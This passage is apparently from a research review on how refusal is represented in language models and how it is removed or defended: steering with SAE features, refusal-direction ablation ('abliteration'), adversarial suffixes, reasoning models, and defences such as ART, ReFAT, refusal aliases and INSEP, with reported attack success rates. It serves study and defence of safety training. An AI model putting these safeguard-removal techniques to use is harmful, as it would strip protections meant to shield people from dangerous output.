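Half of the shared part remains, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. Averaging all 11 directions keeps $c$ in full but shrinks each $s_i$ to an eleventh of its size, so ablating the average removes 11/12 of the shared part. This calculation matches the broad result, though real features don't divide so neatly. It doesn't account for the result in Qwen, where one category's direction works nearly as well as the mixture.

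### What it cost to steer refusal through a feature

Two years earlier, SAE features had looked like a possible way to strengthen refusal without retraining. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) collected the features active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused a single dangerous request. They tested which of these features made the model refuse other prompts more often, chose the one that did so most consistently, and held its activity at a fixed high value.

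| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unsafe prompts (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refusals of safe prompts (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

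The steering also helped against Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Strong steering reduced the attack's average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%. But a system prompt telling the model to consider safety reduced it to 29.4%, with almost no loss on the three benchmarks.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy. On MMLU, steering made the model much more likely to choose option C, whatever the question. Amplifying an unrelated feature, which made the model bring up Western philosophy, reduced general performance at least as much. The damage therefore seems to come from amplifying a feature in this way, and isn't evidence that refusal in particular is tied to knowledge or arithmetic. A preliminary check on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off.

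Directional ablation did far less damage to Arditi and colleagues' models. One likely reason is that the activations on a harmless prompt have only a small component along the refusal direction, so ablation removes little, whereas fixing a feature at a high value disturbs the computation on every prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier flags the prompt as suspicious. They also used a fairly small SAE, and a larger one with finer features might do less damage.

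### How a steering vector produces a refusal

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced what happens to a refusal vector after it enters the model. They ran the same prompt with and without steering and used a form of activation patching to estimate how much each connection between the model's parts contributed to the change in its answer. A circuit is a subset of these connections. To test one, they kept its connections at their steered values, set all the others to their unsteered values, and calculated

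$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the next token of the steered answer to that of the unsteered one. $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full steered model and $\varnothing$ the model with no steering. In three models with two to eight billion weights, circuits with 8% to 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect.

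The researchers compared three refusal vectors in two of the models, one from the difference-in-means and two from different kinds of training. The vectors were not very alike, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more when a smaller circuit was compared with a larger one. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while randomly chosen circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

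The vectors can differ so much because most of their numbers have little effect on steering. Cheng and colleagues set between 85% and 96% of a vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and kept most of the steering effect. In one Llama model, nine of the 3,072 numbers were almost enough to produce the effect. Cosine similarity is calculated from all the numbers, including those with little effect, so a low value is poor evidence that two vectors work through different mechanisms. The same caution applies to the 11 categories.

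The team also separated two things that attention does. For each token, an attention head decides which earlier tokens to draw on, and it determines what information to take from them:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The scores $A_{ij}$ select which tokens the head reads from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ turns the stream at token $j$ into the information the head carries over. Holding all the scores at their unsteered values reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, while holding the carried information at its unsteered values reduced it by 64%. One head in the smallest model turned all three vectors into words close in meaning to "forbidden", although one of those vectors gave no meaningful words when decoded directly.

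In Arditi and colleagues' experiment with an adversarial suffix, by contrast, the important heads changed which part of the prompt they drew on. A steering vector largely bypasses that selection. Cheng and colleagues mapped only the part of the network after the point where the vector is added, so their circuits show how the vector changes the answer but not how a model ordinarily comes to refuse, which may involve connections that steering doesn't use. They also left the role of the MLPs mostly unexamined, although blocking the vector's direct effect on them reduced steering by 45%.

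### Cones of refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* gives the best evidence that the 11 categories and the three vectors do not all lead to one shared mechanism. It searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. The search started from a random direction and adjusted it until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left answers to harmless requests unchanged.

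They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone with $N$ dimensions contains every mixture

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ perpendicular directions $b_i$, apart from zero. With two dimensions this is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the corner of a room, extended outwards without end. The weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would turn a direction that strengthens refusal into one that weakens it. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest sampled directions became much less effective, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

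Five perpendicular directions can't all be close to one "true" refusal direction. The squares of their cosine similarities with it add up to at most 1, so at least one of those squares is 0.2 or less. Ablating the corresponding direction would directly remove no more than a fifth of the true direction.

Ablating one direction might still remove others indirectly. Suppose that an early layer writes 2 along a direction $v$, and a later layer reads this and writes 2 along a perpendicular direction $r$. Normally the residual stream ends up with 2 along each. If a researcher ablates $v$, the later layer has nothing to read and writes nothing, so $r$ disappears too, even though the researcher didn't ablate it. The researchers saw this kind of interaction with a refusal direction they found perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one reduced the amount of the other in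 later layers.

They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction not change the stream's cosine similarity with the other at any layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this condition. Each made models comply far more often than random directions did, though directions found later were weaker. In a small Gemma model, the attack success rate kept rising as the researchers ablated more of these directions together, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

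To test whether a prompt can affect such directions, the researchers searched for adversarial suffixes that would suppress one of the independent ones. The suffixes they found made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Ordinary tokens can therefore affect this direction, but it remains unclear how much the model relies on it when nobody is attacking. The researchers also trained all their directions towards the same sample answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

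The optimised directions had fewer side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across the models tested, the optimised directions reduced this loss by about 40% on average. Some of the harm to truthfulness therefore comes from removing things other than refusal that the difference-in-means direction also contains.

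Cheng and colleagues' finding of shared circuits doesn't contradict these results, because the team did not choose its three vectors to be independent. Vectors trained without that condition may well all work through the most effective circuits, while less effective ones also exist.

### Registering harm while complying

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* takes its harmfulness and refusal directions from different places in the prompt. In Llama 2 7B, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1, so ablating one would directly remove about 1% of the other ($0.1^2 = 0.01$).

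In the main causal test, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". The model therefore had to use an agreeable word to call a request harmful and a word of refusal to call it harmless. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction moved the model's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction left the answers at "No".

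The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement and doesn't simply make it say no. The second is less conclusive, because the refusal direction may not affect the judgement, or it may shift the judgement but push so strongly towards "No" that it hides the shift.

To find out whether models still register harm when they comply, the researchers compared the activation $h$ at the end of each instruction with the average activations for harmful and harmless ones:

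$$s = \cos(h,\mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h,\mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The researchers averaged this score over the layers and took a positive average to mean that the model had registered the request as harmful. Among harmful requests that the models had accepted, the average was positive for 93.9% in Llama 2 7B, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 8B and 54.6% in Qwen2 7B. So a model may register a request as harmful and still comply with it.

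The score also depended on the kind of attack. For requests that succeeded because of an adversarial suffix, it was positive at least 91% of the time in every model. For requests reworded to persuade the model, it was positive 41.6% to 75.0% of the time. A suffix seems to act mainly on the refusal signal, whereas persuasion can also make a request register as harmless.

Further training can have an effect similar to the suffix's. After the researchers trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models accepted new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. A monitor based on this score could therefore still flag harmful requests after the model has stopped refusing them, but only if the model's operator keeps the monitor running.

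The study also found that harmfulness directions varied between types of risk, while refusal directions were more alike. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found 11 distinct directions, but the results differ mostly because the two studies counted different things as refusal. The types of risk all concern safety, and the safety directions in the 11-category study also grouped together. The larger differences appeared when that study included refusals unrelated to harm.

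### Models without attention

All of this evidence comes from transformers. State-space and recurrent models replace attention with a running state that they update at each token. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether refusal takes the same form in such models. They tested Falcon-Mamba (state-space), RWKV-6 (recurrent) and Zamba2, which combines state-space layers with attention.

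Researchers gave a transformer and a second model the same prompts and looked for the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. A rotation can't stretch or reshape a space, so a good fit suggests the two models arrange the information in similar ways. They rotated Llama 3.1's refusal direction into each of the other models, removed it there, and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

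| Model and place of removal | Before | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The clearest result is from Falcon-Mamba, where removing Llama's rotated direction worked about as well as removing the model's own direction, which had a 41.5% success rate. In RWKV-6, even a random direction caused nearly a third of harmful requests to succeed, so only part of the effect is specific to refusal. At Zamba2's attention layers, the effect was too small to support a conclusion.

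Bosco and Srinivasan found that where they estimated the direction mattered more than where they applied it. They estimated it either from a layer's fresh output alone or from the accumulated stream, then added it while Falcon-Mamba processed prompts containing a jailbreak that had succeeded 98% of the time. With a direction estimated from the fresh output, the attack success rate fell to 6%, whether they added it to that output or to the stream. With a direction estimated from the stream, the success rate was 100%.

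Steering with the stream's direction made the model's text incoherent, and the automatic judge could count incoherent text as compliance, so the last figure does not mean that the model gave useful harmful answers. In a test of an existing method that also takes its direction from the stream, only 9.5% of responses to harmful prompts were coherent.

However, Arditi and colleagues extracted working refusal directions from the residual stream of 13 transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that one could work over a narrow range of low steering strengths. Bosco and Srinivasan's result is better read as showing how much steering a model tolerates than as proof that the stream contains no usable refusal direction.

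The researchers also showed that information about harm can be present in a part of the model that doesn't control refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, a simple classifier could detect harmful requests from the quantity that sets how strongly each token updates the running state. But when the researchers held that quantity constant, the model refused as before. Steering along one direction wasn't always enough. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character still succeeded 30% of the time after steering, down from 81.5%, and lowering that rate further required a second direction. As a defence, the method did no better than sending a fixed refusal message whenever the same classifier detected harm.

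One direction can be enough to control refusal even if refusal involves more than that direction. An edit can switch off most refusals by disrupting something they depend on, so we can learn little from its success about what else refusal involves. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests can still have separate refusal directions, refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, and represent harm. Protecting one known direction would therefore leave the others open to attack.

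## Does reasoning before answering protect refusal?

A chat model that answers immediately has to refuse or comply from its first words. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so it might still detect a harmful request after someone has tampered with its activations. Whether this protects refusal depends on whether the tampering also changes the chain of thought.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 800,000 samples from its much larger reasoning model, R1. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, there is no record of safety training specific to the small model, so its refusal behaviour probably comes from Llama and from imitating R1.

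### Keeping, removing and rewriting the reasoning

Yang and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones. To push the model towards compliance, they subtracted a multiple of this vector from the residual stream at every token. They tested the steering on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the model refused without steering. An automated judge, which had agreed with human labels on 86% of a small sample, classified each answer as a refusal or not.

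| Written reasoning | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 0% |
| Original | On, direction from the end of the instruction | 39% |
| Original | On, direction from the end of the reasoning | 43% |
| None | On, direction from the end of the instruction | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | On, direction from the end of the instruction | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | Off | 48% |

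In the rows with the original reasoning, the researchers gave the model the reasoning it had written before any steering and let it write only a new answer. Steering could therefore change the activations but not the reasoning text. The model still refused about six requests in ten, and the source of the direction made little difference. The 39% and 43% are the best results at any layer, so steering at most layers did worse.

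Removing the reasoning raised compliance from 39% to 70% under the same kind of steering. With 100 requests per condition, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues infer that the original reasoning had counteracted the steering. When they let the model write new reasoning while they steered it, compliance reached 94%. They then tested the new reasoning without steering, and the model complied with 48% of the requests.

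Steering alone therefore reversed 39 refusals and the new text alone reversed 48. Even if these were all different requests, they would add up to only 87, so at least seven of the 94 needed both. The true number is probably higher. If the two had worked independently of each other, the share of requests that gave way to at least one of them alone would have been

$$1-(1-0.39)(1-0.48)\approx 0.68$$

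and about 26 of the 94 would have needed both. This comparison is rough, because the best layer may have differed between conditions. But it supports the conclusion that Yang and colleagues draw, which is that the activations and the written reasoning hold refusal jointly. Changing either one alone left about half of the refusals or more in place.

### Does the reasoning resist, or does the model just follow it?

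The researchers go further and describe the reasoning as actively rebuilding the refusal signal, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They had chosen requests that the model refused, so the original reasoning always came from a run that ended in refusal. When the model refuses after reading that reasoning, it may only be continuing a text that argues for refusal. The researchers could have tested this by inserting neutral reasoning of similar length, or an argument for refusal that the model hadn't written, but they report neither test.

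They also did not establish that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision. In the examples they inspected, the original reasoning stressed ethical objections and the steered reasoning left them out, but they did not check whether this held for every request or whether deleting the objections would change the answer. They caution that they haven't shown that the reasoning causes the model's behaviour. That seems too modest for the reasoning as a whole, because replacing it with steering off turned 48 refusals into compliance, so it must affect the answer. It can do so without being faithful, and the experiment doesn't show which parts of it matter.

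The comparison to ordinary chat models also has a problem. Yang and colleagues call 39% much weaker than the effect Arditi and colleagues reported, but Arditi's team suppressed refusal by directional ablation, while Yang's used activation addition. With ablation, the edited models complied with 61% to 80% of HarmBench requests when they had no system prompt, and the 70% for the model without reasoning falls within that range. A fairer comparison would have applied the same steering to a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

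### Ordinary use

The 39% figure comes from an unusual setup in which an unsteered model writes the reasoning and a steered one writes the answer. In practice, someone who steers a model or edits its weights normally does so for both the reasoning and the answer, so the relevant figure is 94%. That is higher than the 70% for the model without reasoning, so reasoning made this model easier to steer into compliance when the intervention applied throughout.

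Yang and colleagues suggest that suppressing the reasoning could work as a defence. It would help only partly against steering, because 70% of the requests still succeeded in their own experiments. The person running the model would also have to suppress the reasoning, and in this case that person is the attacker.

Without steering, the case for removing the reasoning is much stronger. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the same 8B model 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another public test set. Its output was safe for 46.6% of them when it reasoned normally and for 99.7% when they forced it to skip the reasoning. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the rate rose from 48.8% to 96.8%. Five other models from the R1 family, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

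Part of this gain comes from the scoring, which covered the reasoning as well as the answer. An empty chain of thought can't contain anything unsafe. Across the R1 models, 22.4% of responses to StrongREJECT combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, and removing the reasoning makes all of these count as safe. But another 36.5% had unsafe answers, and the scoring alone can't explain why these nearly disappeared.

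These results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that removing the reasoning made the model comply more often. The findings differ mainly because the teams removed different reasoning. Yang and colleagues removed text that had led to refusal, while Jiang and colleagues removed whatever the model would have written, which often led to a harmful answer. Reasoning seems to strengthen whichever outcome it is already heading towards. It would therefore protect refusal only when the model starts out leaning towards refusal, and steering changes that initial leaning.

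Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, offer an explanation for why unsteered models fail to refuse. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the residual stream and applied it throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Cutting the reasoning short reduced this drop and made the models refuse more often. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they suppressed refusal at that point, brought the attack success rate below 10%.

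However, the classifier may not measure only refusal. Its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it could have partly learned to recognise dangerous subjects. The high scores during the reasoning might then mean that the models detected harm, which earlier experiments showed doesn't guarantee refusal. Disabling the heads provides stronger evidence because it changed what the models did.

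### How a small early change spreads

The opening of the reasoning has a large influence on the rest. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, steered the same 8B model towards safety instead. They changed its activations only once, at one of the first tokens of the reasoning. On 273 requests from StrongREJECT, the share of outputs in which both the reasoning and the answer were safe rose from 29% to 82%.

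To find out how one change could have such a lasting effect, the researchers tested the change in activations and the change in the next token separately. When they left the activations alone and replaced only the next token with the one the steered model would have written, they got about 98% of the improvement. When they steered the activations but forced the model to write its original next token, the improvement almost vanished. The edit worked by changing one written token, which then altered everything after it.

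This fits the low compliance that Yang and colleagues found when they fixed the reasoning text, which blocks this route. But Zhang and colleagues stopped steering before the model reached its answer, whereas Yang and colleagues continued, so their vector could also affect the answer directly. That may be why rewritten reasoning alone produced only about half of their full effect.

Timing also mattered. With the same direction and strength, Zhang and colleagues got much larger gains from editing at the first few tokens than at slightly later ones. Steering on every prompt doubled the rate of refusals on harmless requests, from 5.3% to 10.7%. When a classifier switched the edit on only for suspicious requests, the rate fell to 5.4%.

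In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Kureha Yamaguchi, Benjamin Etheridge and Andy Arditi found a similar sensitivity without steering. They studied requests that the 8B model refused in some runs and complied with in others. The first few sentences of its reasoning usually determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each, on a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The same sentences had almost the same effect on a Qwen model that DeepSeek had also trained on R1's output, which suggests that both models learned the association from R1.

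### Evidence from other reasoning models

Nobody seems to have repeated all of Yang and colleagues' conditions on another model. Several studies have tested parts of the claim, and the best support comes from Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi. They sampled five chains of thought for each of 2,446 prompts in four models, and five answers for each chain. They then compared the spread of all the scores for a prompt with the average spread among answers that shared the same reasoning:

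$$\sigma[s_i] \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sigma[s_{ij}]$$

Here $s_i$ contains all 25 scores for prompt $i$, $s_{ij}$ contains the five scores that follow chain $j$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If a prompt had only two chains, one always leading to a score of 0 and the other always to 1, the overall standard deviation would be 0.5 and the standard deviation within each chain would be 0, so the choice of reasoning would account for all the variation. In all four models, fixing the reasoning substantially reduced the spread. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003.

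Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, doubt that the reasoning involves much deliberation. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and models from the Qwen, Olmo and Phi families, and trained a classifier to predict the final outcome from the activations at the first token of the reasoning. The classifier ranked a refused request above an answered one 84% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. New continuations generated after the first fifth of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome. In 15% to 34% of the chains, the reasoning switched between supporting refusal and supporting compliance, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

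The two studies are compatible because they explain different kinds of variation. The activations at the first token are almost the same each time a model starts on a given prompt, so they can show which prompts it tends to refuse but hardly why two runs on the same prompt end differently. The written reasoning can explain differences between runs, though for most prompts there may be few to explain. When Ri and colleagues switched reasoning on, between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same usual outcome. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B became more inclined to refuse, and the other three became more inclined to comply.

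Training may account for some of these differences. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall and apply safety rules in its reasoning, while the distilled 8B model learned by imitating finished examples. On prompts with divergent outcomes, GPT-OSS-20B settled on refusal or compliance gradually as it reasoned, unlike the 8B model. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the two models also differ in size, so they can't attribute the contrast to training alone.

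The same team tested directional ablation on all four models. Yang and colleagues describe this line of work as a search for a "caution" direction, whose removal during reasoning makes a model more likely to comply. Ablation increased harmful compliance in every model, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. Some of the apparent resistance may come from this loss of ability. Vague or unconvincing answers scored low and unfinished ones scored zero, so a model that had lost both its refusal and some of its ability would look safer than one that had lost only its refusal.

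Outsiders can also compare how closed models behave with reasoning on and off. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen models, and the main measure of non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. In the larger Qwen model, reasoning changed the wording of refusals more than their number. Refusals without explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and those that gave ethical reasons rose from 75.4% to 82.9%.

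## Can models be trained to keep refusing after the edit?

Because reasoning gives a model little protection against an edit to its weights, several groups have tried to alter models before release so that they keep refusing even after an attacker removes the refusal direction. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that removing refusal has not become uniformly harder in newer generations of open models. "Abliteration" is a common name for weight orthogonalisation applied to the refusal direction.

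Some of these defences spread refusal over a longer answer, some train the model while its refusal direction is missing, and others hide or disguise the direction so that an attacker estimates it wrongly. The researchers all let the attacker compute a new direction from the defended model. This is the minimum for a fair test, because an attacker would download the defended model. In a harder test, the attacker also knows which defence the developer used and adapts the attack to it.

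### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in short, formulaic sentences. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction, making it easy to remove. They had GPT-4o write long refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gave a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, and then the ethical reasons for it. They added 5,711 ordinary questions and answers, fine-tuned three models on the mixture, and applied weight orthogonalisation to the original and fine-tuned versions. A language model judged the answers to 550 harmful questions.

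| Model | Refusal before edit | Refusal after edit | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, ordinary | 100.0% | 20.7% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, long refusals | 100.0% | 92.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, long refusals | 100.0% | 90.9% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ordinary | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
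| Qwen2.5 1.5B, long refusals | 100.0% | 96.7% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The researchers summarise the drop in the ordinary models' refusal rates as 70 to 80 percentage points, and all three dropped by close to 80. The defended models still refused more than 90% of the questions, or between 89.3% and 94.6% according to a second automated judge.

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. The edit then lowered them by another 4.6 points in the defended Llama-2 and 5.2 in the smaller defended Qwen model, compared with about one point in the ordinary version of each. The smaller defended Qwen model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. The larger Qwen model, however, lost less with the defence (0.5 points) than without it (1.6 points).

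Damage of this kind could deter attackers, who usually want a model that stays capable once it stops refusing. When Abu Shairah's team tried many candidate directions on the defended models, the ones that reduced refusal most also tended to lower MMLU scores and worsen text prediction. If that holds generally, attackers cannot remove refusal without also making the model less capable.

However, a loss of five points would deter few people, and MMLU can detect only some kinds of damage. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that an attacker could also keep two copies of the model, sending harmful requests to the edited copy and everything else to the intact one. The damage would then matter only if it made the harmful answers worse, which a general knowledge test doesn't measure.

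The reason the defence works is less clear. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The edit shortened it by about 29 to 34 units in the ordinary models but only 8 to 14 in the defended ones, and the researchers argue that the defended models keep refusing because the distance is better preserved. The distances after the edit don't fit this explanation well. Ordinary Llama-2 had a larger distance than the defended version (83 units against 61) but refused far fewer of the questions (20.7% against 92.7%).

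Another possibility is that the defended model has not started computing its refusal by the end of the prompt, because its response opens with a neutral overview. The standard attack takes its averages from the prompt, so it would then miss much of what produces the refusal. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the longer refusals and adapted the attack to them. Their models were also small, with at most seven billion weights.

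### Training while the direction is missing

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing in its intact state and places no constraint on what it does after an edit. Kuo and colleagues add that constraint in a method they call abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, the procedure makes a temporary copy of the model and removes the refusal direction from it, using whichever version of the edit makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original model to reduce

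$$\mathcal{L} = -\gamma_1 \log\big(C_{\text{edited}}(y^-) + \varepsilon\big) + \gamma_2\, C_{\text{original}}(y^+)$$

Here $y^-$ is a harmful answer and $y^+$ is a refusal. $C$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives an answer a low probability. The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely in the edited copy, and the second falls as refusal becomes more likely in the original. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ weight the two terms, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. Because of the logarithm, raising $C_{\text{edited}}$ from 1 to 2 lowers the first term as much as raising it from 2 to 4, so making an already unlikely answer even less likely has a diminishing effect on the loss.

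On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the attack success rate after the edit from 93% to 49%. It also helped when added to two defences against harmful fine-tuning. The success rate fell from 76% to 55% with TAR, which simulates such fine-tuning during safety training, and from 80% to 64% with SEAM, which arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general ability. Both combinations left the rate higher than the 49% with ART alone.

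The same was true on Llama 3.1 8B, where ART alone reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 65% and ART combined with TAR reduced it to 67%. The combination helped against a different attack, harmful fine-tuning. The success rate there was 43.0% with both defences and 76.8% with ART alone, which was about the same as with no defence.

These rates are higher than an attacker would get from a single edited model, because Kuo and colleagues tried many versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. Even so, they acknowledge that no defence they tested stops the attack completely, which they attribute to harmful knowledge remaining in the weights. When ART was the only defence on Gemma, the model refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none, but adding ART to TAR reduced over-refusal.

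The attacker in these tests could search widely. In some tests the attacker also supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, which raised the success rate against ART on Gemma from 49% to 67%. But the edit was the same kind that ART uses in training, and the study included no attack designed to exploit ART's weaknesses.

ReFAT, an older method, also trains the model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested it on Llama-3 8B in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. After ordinary ablation, the attack success rate was 4.4%, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. They then ran an automated attack that tried different versions of the weight edit over 200 trials and kept the most successful. This attack succeeded 85.3% of the time against ReFAT and 88.7% against no defence, so ReFAT gave almost no protection against it.

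ReFAT was also much weaker in some other models, even against ordinary ablation, which succeeded 57.6% of the time on Mistral 7B and 52.9% on GLM-4 9B. The defence also severely damaged GLM-4 9B's ability to hold a conversation. The team tried only a few settings for each model, so better tuning might have helped.

ART held up better in a separate test by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, but it had the same weakness. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. On Qwen2.5 7B, ART lowered the score after ordinary ablation from 0.80 to 0.16, but an automated search for a more effective edit raised it to 0.60.

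### Giving the direction an alias

Other defences try to prevent the attacker from finding the direction at all. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the parts of a model that write to the residual stream so that they write a random vector, the alias, where they would have written refusal. With one refusal direction $\hat r$ and one alias $a$, the edit to a writing matrix $W$ is

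$$W' = W + (a - \hat r)\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}W$$

In the earlier example, $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and a part of the model writes $(2,\ 1)$, which has a component of 2 along $\hat r$ and becomes $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ after ablation. If the alias is $(0.5,\ -0.1)$, the edited part writes $(0.8,\ -0.6) + 2\times(0.5,\ -0.1) = (1.8,\ -0.8)$.

If the alias were zero, this formula would be weight orthogonalisation. The defence thus begins with an edit close to the attack. The model can continue to refuse only because Truong also adjusts the parts that read from the stream, so that they produce nearly the same output from the altered stream as they did before.

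Truong measured refusal on a score that rises as the model refuses more and can be negative. After ablation, the alias raised the score by 2.16 points on Llama-3 8B, from 5.69 to 7.85, and by 14.70 points on Gemma-2 9B, from −16.01 to −1.31. Despite the larger gain, Gemma's score still fell from above 7 before the attack to below zero with the defence in place. The paper's attack success rates don't help to interpret these scores because they seem to come from models before ablation, since even the undefended models had a rate of only 2%.

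The defence lowered Llama's scores only slightly, by 0.35 points on MMLU and 1.4 points on the mathematics test GSM8K. Gemma's MMLU score fell by 4.9 points, and its GSM8K score fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong thinks Gemma lost more because he replaced four directions in each edited part of the model, compared with one in Llama.

Brugere and colleagues also tested the aliases on Qwen2.5 7B, where the harm score after ablation was only 0.04. But just 54% of the responses were coherent and 53% answered the question, so much of the apparent safety came from damage to the model. Aliases might do better with tuning, since the researchers used one default configuration, whereas Truong had tuned the method separately for each model.

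Truong tested the defence only against ordinary ablation, recomputing the direction from the defended model. He acknowledges that repeated searches or more sophisticated extraction methods might get past the alias.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

An alias moves the refusal signal elsewhere, but the difference-in-means may still pick it up. Brugere and colleagues try to shrink the difference itself. Their method, INSEP, measures how well the refusal direction separates the two kinds of prompt:

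$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Each $m$ is the average position of a set of prompts along the direction, and each $v$ is the variance of those positions. If the averages are 4 apart and both variances are 1, then $d = 16/2 = 8$ and the two sets hardly overlap. If training moves the averages to only 1 apart, with the same variances, $d$ falls to 0.5 and the sets overlap heavily. Shrinking all the activations would not lower $d$, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor.

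At each step, the training procedure picks the prompts that are easiest to separate and reduces $d$ on them. Other terms in the training objective preserve which prompts the model refuses and which it answers. The model must therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so it has to encode the difference in a form that removing the estimated direction doesn't erase.

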